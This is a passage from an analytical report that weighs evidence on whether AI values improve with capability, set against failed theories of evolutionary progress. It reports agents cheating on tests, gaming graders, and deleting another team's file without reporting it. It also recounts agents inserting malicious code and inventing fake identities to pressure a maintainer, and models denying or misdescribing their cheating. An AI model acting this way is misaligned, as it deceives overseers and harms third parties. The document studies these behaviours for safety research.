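Later work supports part of the optimists' case. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) describes an OpenAI study in which a model rewarded for traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios then did better on several other tests of good behaviour. Samyani and Jozdien got similar results when they repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that anyone can download. That model also became better at resisting instructions to play a bad character. The effect was much weaker in other models they tried, possibly because the training data was not good enough to improve models that already behaved well.

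So the effects of both good and bad training can spread, which is encouraging for developers who train their models carefully. This doesn't support the case for benevolence by default, because in all these experiments the researchers' choice of examples or rewards determined whether the model got better or worse. Greater capability gave no obvious protection either. Betley and colleagues found almost no emergent misalignment in GPT-4o mini, which is smaller and less capable than GPT-4o, though a comparison of two models is weak evidence for a trend.

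Traits are also less closely connected than either side sometimes suggests. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the damage from narrow training as broad but uneven, since a model may answer some questions badly and others well. They could predict some of this pattern from the model's internal activity when it read the questions before the narrow training, so what a model has already learned seems to affect where the damage appears. They also tried different training schedules but found no convincing one that taught the narrow task equally well with less general harm.

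### How often agents cheat

Many companies now use models as agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent can cheat, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work or crossing a boundary it should respect. In one test, an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

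That test comes from the security company Gray Swan, which published cheating rates for 20 models in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives each model's average rate over 25 scenarios, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports further results from the same test.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
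| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Someone who expects values to improve with capability could find support here. Some of the most capable models cheat very little, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheats less than the older Opus 5. The estimates are imprecise (for Opus 5.5 the likely range is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent), but the gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is too large to be due to chance.

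Differences in how often models cheat may depend more on which company made them than on how capable they are. OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models with the lowest rates. Sol is cheaper than Astra but cheats almost as rarely, as one would expect if OpenAI had trained both not to cheat. Both companies know about the problem and have strong commercial reasons to fix it.

A capable agent also has less need to cheat. Suppose two equally dishonest agents each cheat on half of the tasks they can't do properly. If the weaker agent can't do 60 per cent of the tasks and the stronger one can't do 4 per cent, the weaker will cheat on 30 per cent of all tasks and the stronger on 2 per cent. The stronger agent appears fifteen times more honest, but it would cheat as often as the weaker one if the tasks were so hard that it couldn't do 60 per cent of them.

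Gray Swan's results therefore show that a model can be very capable and still rarely cheat, and that models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The results would be better evidence about capability if they included versions of the same model from before its developer trained it to behave well.

Another set of tests shows less improvement. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave five models cybersecurity tasks with clear rules, in which they had to find hidden strings of text. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.5 in 11.4 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 per cent. If each model had about 475 runs, chance alone would often produce differences of two percentage points, so these three OpenAI models were practically equal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7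 cheated in 9.1 per cent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent.

### A training run without safety lessons

The closest to a fair test is *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. It examined versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run aimed to make the model more capable and included no safety training, so the versions show what happened to the model's behaviour when nobody was trying to improve that behaviour.

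The researchers wanted to know whether the model had learned to do whatever its grader rewarded rather than what its developers intended. A grader is usually another program that scores the model's work. In one example, a late version of the model had to produce a random odd number. A stray piece of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

One such answer is weak evidence, because a model may distrust what it reads in a prompt or simply get confused. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by further training. They wrote imitation news articles, textbooks and academic papers about what the grader liked, and trained two copies of each version on them. One copy learned that the grader preferred a compact way of writing a loop in a computer program, while the developers preferred the ordinary way. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers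 then asked both copies to write programs and calculated

grader gap = rate of compact loops in the first copy − rate in the second

If the first copy uses compact loops 70 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative if the model followed the developers instead. Comparing two copies with opposite beliefs also cancels out any general tendency to use compact loops, since both copies would share it.

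The gap tended to grow from earlier to later versions. The researchers also set other authorities against each other, such as users against developers, and those gaps changed much less and stayed close to zero. So the training had made the model more responsive to the grader, not more obedient in general.

The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it can't complete its task without that tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and the other had learned the opposite. These beliefs made little difference to the early version, but the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

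To check that the method measures what it should, the researchers tested it on a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat. That version's grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The o3 run is fairly strong evidence against the idea that a model's values improve by themselves as it learns to do harder tasks. The run was a good opportunity for that to happen, and the model learned to seek high scores from its grader instead. But the run doesn't show that intelligence makes a model seek reward, because the training had reinforced reward-seeking.

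The effect may not be general either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after a similar kind of training, but did not find the effect. This was a project for a training course and can't overturn the original study, but it suggests that the result depends on the model or on details of the training.

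If some models do seek reward, tests of good behaviour become harder to interpret. Such a model will behave well whenever a grader appears to reward good behaviour, and may stop when nobody appears to be grading. Gray Swan's lowest cheating rates could come from honest models or from models that are good at predicting what a tester wants to see.

Researchers are now trying to explain why reinforcement learning favours some traits over others. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make each trait more or less common during training. With such measurements, researchers could compare and test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

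Here is how one such pressure might work, using invented numbers. Suppose a developer gives a model 1,000 rounds of practice. If every round uses the same task, a trick that works only on that task can earn a reward 1,000 times. If the developer spreads the rounds evenly over 100 tasks, the trick can earn a reward only ten times, but a habit of working out what the grader wants can still earn one 1,000 times. So can a habit of doing each task honestly and well, provided that the graders reward it. In this example variety favours general habits, good or bad, and the difference in reward between good and bad ones depends on how often the graders make mistakes that a model can exploit.

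### Calling an act wrong and doing it anyway

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that asking a model about its bad behaviour is an unreliable way to detect it. When researchers asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not always admit them, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, since they often admitted the action but described it as allowed. If so, their mistake came partly from a lack of knowledge, and a more capable model might make it less often.

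*AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that during the institute's testing of Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to approve it. Misunderstanding is a less convincing explanation here, because an agent that invents people to pressure a maintainer presumably expects him to refuse otherwise. But the incident alone doesn't show whether the agent would have called the deception wrong.

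The models that did call their own cheating wrong are a clearer example of Dung's distinction between knowing what is right and caring about it, because they gave the right moral answer after acting against it. They may not have considered whether cheating was wrong until someone asked. Their behavior shows that a good answer to a moral question is weak evidence of good conduct, even from a very capable model. It doesn't prove that they had no good values, since people also break rules they sincerely accept.

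## Comparing the two bodies of evidence

Tests of current AI models provide evidence about benevolence by default. The history of biology may also provide evidence, but only if people who believe in evolutionary progress reason similarly to those who believe in benevolent machines.

Nobody seems to have published a full comparison of the two, although several writers have compared parts of them. Yudkowsky's *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (2008) discusses biologists who expected animals to limit their own breeding for the common good. In the comments below the essay, he dismissed vague arguments that an AI design would turn out friendly. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines essays by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who head OpenAI and Anthropic, and finds in both a story of human progress that makes advanced AI seem inevitable. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025)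 compares research on scheming AI with failed attempts to teach apes language.

Anyone who argues that a trend will lead to a good outcome has to choose the trend, collect cases, decide which end counts as higher, propose a cause, say how far the change will go, and deal with the cases that don't fit. For each step, the table pairs an argument about evolution with one about AI. The pairings are this report's own analysis, and different pairs might give different answers.

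| Step | Argument about evolution | Argument about AI | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a trend | Fossils from fish to humans | History's path to liberal democracy | Closely |
| Collecting cases | Marsh's horses | The models that companies release | Closely |
| Setting the standard | Lamarck's ranking by likeness to humans | Ranking chatbots by stages of moral reasoning | Partly |
| Proposing a cause | Whitman's limits on variation | Values absorbed from human text | Closely |
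| Extending the trend | Spencer's perfect humanity | A superintelligence that knows and follows moral truth | Only in the conclusion |
| Handling awkward cases | Arms races | Cooperation between intelligent agents | Closely, if the claim has conditions |

### The trend and the sample

A naturalist in 1860 who traced the vertebrates from fish to humans was following a real sequence, but he had chosen the one that led to himself rather than a lineage such as the bacteria, which had remained bacteria over the same period.

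Amodei makes a similar choice in a 2024 essay. He argues that people's simple moral intuitions "lead eventually to rule of law, democracy, and Enlightenment values", and that AI could get us there sooner. *The Compulsory Imaginary* objects that this treats liberal democracy as the logical endpoint of human morality, when history might have gone differently. The objection is fair, because citizens of a liberal democracy can easily find a historical trend that ends with their own system.

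However, Amodei doesn't believe in benevolence by default. In the same essay he says he sees no strong reason to think AI will inherently favour democracy and peace, and he wants democracies to work for that result. His choice of trend resembles the naturalist's, but his forecast about machines doesn't depend on it.

Both samples are biased towards what survived. Marsh's horses formed a straight line partly because he was tracing the ancestors of the only surviving genus. People who judge AI by the models on sale see only the versions that companies liked enough to release after testing several. But the missing cases are much easier to find in AI. Palaeontologists needed about sixty years to dig up the side branches that showed the horse series was not a straight line. A company that has kept its rejected models could test them now and publish the results, though nobody outside the company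 could.

### Who decides what is higher

Lamarck ranked animals by how closely their bodies resembled ours, which put whales at the bottom of the mammals. Heylighen says that chatbots' moral reasoning improves as they become better at reasoning in general, but his standard has some of the same weakness as Lamarck's. He relies on the stages of moral development described by the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, and says that recent chatbots seem to have reached the highest ones.

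Kohlberg asked people about dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and ranked the reasons they gave. Fear of punishment came near the bottom, respect for law and custom in the middle, and universal principles at the top. Because he scored only the reasons, a person could reach the top by arguing for or against the theft. He didn't score what people did when they faced real temptations. A language model trained on a great deal of moral philosophy should easily produce reasons of the highest kind.

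Like Lamarck, Kohlberg ranked something close to himself highest, the kind of argument that moral philosophers admire. The psychologist Carol Gilligan complained in 1982 that his original study had followed only boys and that his scale undervalued care for particular people. The similarity to Lamarck is only partial, because Kohlberg's scale does measure something related to morality, whereas a whale's missing hind legs have no bearing on its merits.

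Even if we had a perfect moral scale, a machine that scored highest on it could still be bad for the people who built it. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks points out that anyone who expects smarter machines to treat us well must also assume that the true moral claims "are good for humans if AIs apply them". Nobody can check that assumption, because neither philosophers nor the public agree on which moral code is best.

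### Limits on variation and values from text

Whitman, the pigeon breeder, thought that development makes some variations likely and others very unlikely, and that selection then acts on whatever appears. Heylighen makes a similar claim about language models. Human writing makes some continuations likely and others extremely rare, so he expects models to give ethical answers "by default". Later training and users' preferences act on these tendencies, much as selection acts on variations in pigeons.

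The forum essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* makes a claim even closer to Whitman's. It argues that intelligence "is not a neutral engine" to which anyone could attach any goal, but that superintelligence does not imply friendliness. On this view, some kinds of mind are more likely to appear than others, but this does not guarantee a particular outcome.

The history of biology supports this kind of argument for good machine values more than any other. Biologists eventually found good evidence that biased mutation can influence the direction of evolution, although it can't push a trait far against strong selection. The cause is also easier to study in AI, because a company can look up what its model was trained on, while Whitman could only guess at what happened inside a developing pigeon.

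Biology also suggests when the values a model learns from text might last. In Stoltzfus's protein simulations, biased mutation had a lasting effect only if several designs worked well. Similarly, a model's early decency might survive training on tasks where honest and dishonest methods earn the same reward, but not where dishonesty earns more. This is a guess based on an analogy, but researchers could test it by training copies of one model on both kinds of task.

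### Spencer's perfect humanity and the moral truth

Spencer expected humanity to become morally perfect, and the argument from moral truth leads to a morally perfect machine, in both cases without anyone having to arrange it. Both arguments also rely partly on a definition. Spencer defined all imperfection as unfitness, so adaptation could remove it. Some believers in motivating moral truths say that someone knows such a truth only if she also cares about it.

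The two conclusions rest on entirely different evidence. Spencer relied on a trend and a biological law, that children inherit the effects of their parents' habits. The argument from moral truth relies on philosophical premises and uses no trend. Weismann's attack on the inheritance of acquired characters badly damaged Spencer's argument, but no discovery about heredity could damage the philosophical one.

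The arguments also differ in how many endpoints they allow. Häggström suggests picturing an AI's final goal as a point that moves through a space of possible goals whenever the AI revises it. Armstrong pointed out to him that under the orthogonality thesis the point could settle almost anywhere, whereas the argument from moral truth allows only one endpoint. Häggström adds that there might be some number in between. An AI's starting goal might then determine which of a few endpoints it reached, just as a ball released on a hillside rolls into the valley below it. Developers would then need to find out which endpoints are good and give the AI a starting goal that leads to one of them.

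Spencer considered only one possible end point. If Häggström's middle possibility is right, intelligence would limit which goals a machine could end up with, but careful design would still determine whether the result was good or terrible.

Sekatskaya takes moral realism seriously but is much less confident than Spencer. If moral truths resemble mathematical ones, she sees "a decent chance" that humans and AI would come to agree on them. She is not certain, because it is unclear what the moral truths are or how anyone discovers them. She also notes that people can break moral laws but not physical ones, whereas Spencer treated moral improvement as if it were a physical law. If an AI discovered moral truths that conflicted with its instructions, she thinks it would have a duty to disobey us, which most people would not consider safe.

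### Arms races, cooperation and awkward cases

An arms-race explanation predicts when the trend should fail. If poisonous newts made garter snakes resistant, snakes should have little resistance where newts have little poison. This is the case on Vancouver Island, so the snakes there, which looked like an exception, are evidence that newt poison drives resistance.

The best version of the cooperation argument works the same way. Sekatskaya expects intelligent agents to arrive at moral rules only if cooperation keeps benefiting everyone. The laboratory games support this condition as well as the general claim, since even high-scoring players seldom cooperated when they expected to part soon. Selection no longer favors a burdensome resistance once a snake population stops meeting poisonous newts, and similarly, a machine that no longer needs people may have no reason to keep rules that protect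 them.

The forum essay *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* states the claim more broadly. It calls cooperation "a convergent attractor in complex adaptive systems" and defection "the pathological exception, not the default". (An attractor is a state that a system tends to move towards from many starting points.) The essay does warn about people using weaker AI to seize power before superintelligence arrives. But without a definition of "pathological" set in advance, any number of defectors can be dismissed as exceptions. Tapeworms and cuckoos, for example, have done well without cooperating with their hosts, and it is hard to see why they should count as pathological.

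Lamarck protected his ladder of life in much the same way, by blaming circumstances for every animal that didn't fit. Strong internalists instead protect their view by denying that an ethics professor whose judgements don't motivate her is making real moral judgements. As Dung argues, that settles only what to call her judgements, so it can't reassure anyone about machines.

### A poor precedent and a better one

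Orthogenesis, the best-known theory of built-in direction that biologists gave up, is a poor match for benevolence by default. It gave its supporters no reason to expect the next step to be an improvement. Eimer thought the patterns his butterflies acquired were useless, and other supporters believed that internal trends had killed the Irish elk and the last ammonites.

The wider public understood the theory in that gloomy sense. Fallon (2023) shows how palaeontologists, adventure novelists and social reformers, among them H. G. Wells and Marie Stopes, linked directed evolution with decadence and treated some extinct animals as moral examples of failure. Reformers hoped that humans could escape the fixed course that had led other animals to extinction, but feared that they might not. As late as 1951, the British prehistorian Jacquetta Hawkes wrote of a "merciless force in evolution" that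 carried trends to excess.

The elk in the old story of orthogenesis seems more like an imagined paperclip maximiser than a benevolent machine, because both keep going in one direction long after it has stopped helping anyone. The failure of orthogenesis is therefore very weak evidence against benevolent machines.

A closer precedent comes from ecology. Yudkowsky's essay *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* describes biologists such as Vero Wynne-Edwards, who believed before the mid-1960s that predators limit their breeding so that their group does not run out of prey. These biologists were predicting a good outcome that nobody had to arrange, and they explained it by saying that restrained groups would outlast greedy ones.

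The difficulty is that greedy foxes also eat the rabbits that restrained foxes leave alone. Restraint can spread only if

cost to the restrained fox ÷ benefit to its neighbours < relatedness between neighbours

If a fox gives up 5 per cent of its offspring and its neighbours gain 10 per cent, the ratio of loss to gain is 0.5, so neighbouring foxes would need to be about as closely related as brothers and sisters for this restraint to evolve. In one simulation that Yudkowsky cites, unselfish animals gave up only 3 per cent, and wholly unselfish groups did twice as well as wholly selfish ones. Selfish and unselfish animals coexisted in groups of 25, but in groups of 50 the selfish animals took over completely.

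Yudkowsky thinks these biologists started from a picture of natural harmony they found beautiful and then looked for a mechanism. He can't know what they were thinking, and they had some evidence, since many animals do have few young. George Williams and others showed that animals with fewer young often end up with more surviving offspring, so an animal can have few young for selfish reasons. Still, Yudkowsky's warning applies well to anyone who first decides that superintelligence will be kind and then tries out moral truth, cooperation and human text in turn as the reason. Carlsmith could not trace Yudkowsky's story of the cannibal beetles, so the formula is a safer basis for the argument.

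Group selection also had a partial revival. Biologists now accept that it can favour cooperation when neighbours are related, or when a group can punish cheats. Restraint does evolve where most of its benefits go to those who practise it, but not by default.

### How much an improving model should change a belief

Suppose someone gives a 30 per cent chance to the view that intelligence itself improves values. A new generation of models then behaves better than the last. If the view is correct, this improvement was 90 per cent likely. But developers were also trying to make the models behave better, and their effort alone would have made the improvement 70 per cent likely. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the new probability is

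(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.27 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 36 per cent

Belief has hardly moved. Now suppose that the improvement would have been only 10 per cent likely if intelligence did nothing for values. The same observation then gives

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 79 per cent

These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument should be about how likely the improvement would be if the believer were wrong. Both calculations use the same improvement, and the believer predicts it equally well in both. The results differ because the improvement would have been expected anyway in one case and surprising in the other. Palaeontologists learned the same lesson from passive trends, in which an average rises with nothing driving it upward.

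Successive good releases are not independent evidence, because a company that works hard on one model will probably work hard on the next. If ten generations each behaved better than the one before, and each improvement were independent evidence as strong as the first example, the probability would rise from 30 to about 84 per cent. Since the same effort would explain all ten improvements, the later ones add much less than this calculation assumes.

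A model trained without any safety lessons is better evidence, because developer effort can't explain an improvement in its values. The study of OpenAI's o3 found that later versions paid more attention to what their grader would reward, but found no sign that they were coming to value honesty for its own sake. Suppose that result was 80 per cent likely if intelligence does nothing for values and 40 per cent likely if it improves them. Someone who initially put the chance that intelligence improves values at 30 per cent should then lower it to about 18 per cent. A bigger change would be hard to justify from one training run.

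Strong evidence that a cause exists need not show that its effect is large, as Mix points out about fossil trends. Someone who ends at 79 per cent is fairly sure that intelligence improves values somewhat, but the improvement might be very small, and other parts of training could easily undo it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Biologists were explaining changes that had already happened. They knew that horses had ended up with one toe, and they argued about why. People who predict the values of a superintelligence are describing something that doesn't exist yet, and the models they can study may differ from it in important ways. Believers in evolutionary progress were wrong even though their task was easier in this respect.

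Unlike evolution, AI also has designers, as Boudry and Friederich stress in *The Selfish Machine*. If a lineage of deer grows harmful antlers, nobody notices and breeds for smaller ones. Designers could produce the steady improvement that Spencer expected from nature, though it would then be their doing. They could also produce worse machines than any natural process would, because some of them will want weapons.

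Arguments about superintelligence can also influence the people who build it, whereas Hyatt's theories had no effect on how ammonites evolved. A company that believes in benevolence by default may spend less on safety, which would make a benevolent machine less likely if good values depend on effort. A company that believes the opposite may try so hard that its machines turn out well, and people may then think the worry was foolish.

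The most useful difference between the two bodies of evidence is that AI developers can repeat training under altered conditions. Gould thought nobody could rerun evolution, and Lenski managed it only for bacteria in flasks. AI researchers can take one starting model, change one part of its training and compare the results within weeks. They have already tested the effects of insecure code, rewards for honesty, and beliefs about graders this way. Eimer and Osborn argued for decades about whether variation had a direction, but they could not run the experiment that would settle it. Much of the argument about whether capability improves values could be settled for present models if companies were willing to pay for the training runs and publish the results.

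Finally, philosophers have to answer the arguments that start from moral truths or from the nature of reasoning, because neither the evidence from horses nor the experiments can refute them. An experiment could at most show that a particular machine understood such an argument and was unmoved by it, and a moral realist could reply that the machine hadn't really understood.

### What failed theories can teach

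Philosophers of science have long debated what past failures imply for present theories. In 1981 the American philosopher Larry Laudan listed once-successful theories that scientists now reject, including the theories that light travels through an ether and that heat is a fluid called caloric. He guessed that for every successful old theory whose central terms still seem to refer to something real, one could find half a dozen whose terms do not. He concluded that a theory's success is poor evidence that it is true. Other philosophers extended this to argue that our best present theories are probably false too.

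Biologists who once believed in progress by default were mistaken, but Laudan's argument doesn't let us conclude from this that people who believe in it now are probably mistaken too. He was writing about theories that had made successful predictions, and his argument warns against trusting a theory because it works. Orthogenesis made hardly any successful predictions, and benevolence by default hasn't had a chance to make any.

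Counting failures is also unreliable. The philosopher Marc Lange pointed out in 2002 that a few troublesome questions can account for most discarded theories. Suppose scientists answer nine of ten questions correctly at the first attempt, but try 31 answers to the tenth, all of them wrong. Then 31 of the 40 theories they have proposed are false, or about 78 per cent, although nine of their ten current theories are true. Directed evolution was a question of this kind. Nägeli's perfecting process, Haacke's epimorphism, Abel's inertia and Osborn's aristogenesis were four failed attempts at the same problem, so they shouldn't count as four separate warnings about AI.

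Anyone who knows how past scientific disputes ended can choose a precedent to suit almost any conclusion, so the choice mostly reflects what the chooser already believed. Alfred Wegener is a more encouraging precedent than Eimer for believers in benevolent superintelligence, but citing him proves no more. Wegener argued in 1912 that the continents had moved. Most geologists rejected the idea, partly because he could not name a force strong enough to move them. They accepted it in the 1960s because of evidence from the sea floor. A believer in benevolent superintelligence could say that he too has noticed a real pattern whose cause has not yet been discovered.

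It would be fairer to collect many past theories of the same kind, without looking at how they turned out, and then count how many survived. But it isn't clear how to define that kind. Theories of automatic improvement might include Spencer's law, the restrained foxes, and perhaps Adam Smith's argument that traders who seek their own profit often benefit the public. Economists still accept much of Smith's argument, with conditions about competition and honest dealing. The proportion of theories that survived would therefore depend heavily on who chose them.

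Some of Laudan's critics, including Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos, replied that failed theories often contain parts that last. Augustin Fresnel believed that light was a vibration in the ether, and physicists still use his equations to calculate how much light glass reflects. Whitman's idea about limits on variation also lasted, but the drive towards perfection did not. So it makes more sense to ask which part of an argument failed than to accept or reject the whole argument because of the ideas associated with it.

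Kyle Stanford raised a different problem in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), arguing that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the theory that later replaced their own. His main examples were nineteenth-century theories of heredity, including Weismann's. Eimer ruled out selection and concluded that direction must come from within, but neither he nor his opponents had a working idea of the gene. The Bayesian example has the same problem because it allows for only two explanations of improving models, intelligence and developer effort. If there is a third that nobody has thought of, both calculations may be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct.

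### The same questions for hostile AI

People who predict dangerous AI also argue from trends and samples, so they should face the same questions. The trend they mention most often is growing capability. Summerfield and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of task an AI can complete on its own doubles every seven months. Growing capability increases the harm a hostile machine could do, but not the chance that a machine will be hostile.

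The comparison with apes is mainly about how evidence is sampled. In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers thought they had taught apes to use language. When a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird", people thought she had invented a name for it. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted everything he signed. Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim mostly repeated signs until he got what he wanted.

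Summerfield and colleagues think some evidence for scheming is equally weak. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA and told him it was a blind person. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model couldn't browse the web itself. The team's members work at the UK AI Security Institute and want better evidence because they take the danger seriously. They don't claim that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely, in future.

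The standard can also be at fault. In one study of models playing chess against a strong program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of games, which is clearly cheating. But the study's definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves that might have been meant to confuse the opponent, and an unexpected move may just be a bad one. A researcher who looks for hostility can set a standard that favours finding it, as Lamarck did with perfection.

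The researchers' own hopes and fears can influence such choices. Summerfield and colleagues observe that a small, close-knit group wrote most of the papers on scheming. Boudry explains in a summary of *The Selfish Machine* that his coauthor Friederich is much more worried about AI than he is, and that they hoped writing together would cancel out their biases.

Predictions of danger have clearer proposed causes, such as instrumental convergence and, in Hendrycks's argument, competition. Their weakest step is often inferring that what could happen will happen. The forum essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* partly blames the word "orthogonality", which many readers take to mean that intelligence and good values are uncorrelated. A 2016 Econlib post made a similar complaint to Yudkowsky, arguing that "not automatically nice" describes every creature that has ever existed, including humans,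 and that justifying alarm would require showing a substantial chance of AI being dangerously nasty. The post's author did find that plausible, mainly because he expected governments to build such systems on purpose.

Pessimists can also explain away awkward cases. If a model behaves badly, they can count it as evidence of danger, and if it behaves well, they can say it is hiding its true aims. A model may do this, but pessimists need to say what would show that it isn't. Summerfield and colleagues asked for proper comparisons in 2025, and the later o3 study supplied one. If the late version had been equally honest whatever it believed about its grader, that would have counted against the idea that it was seeking reward.
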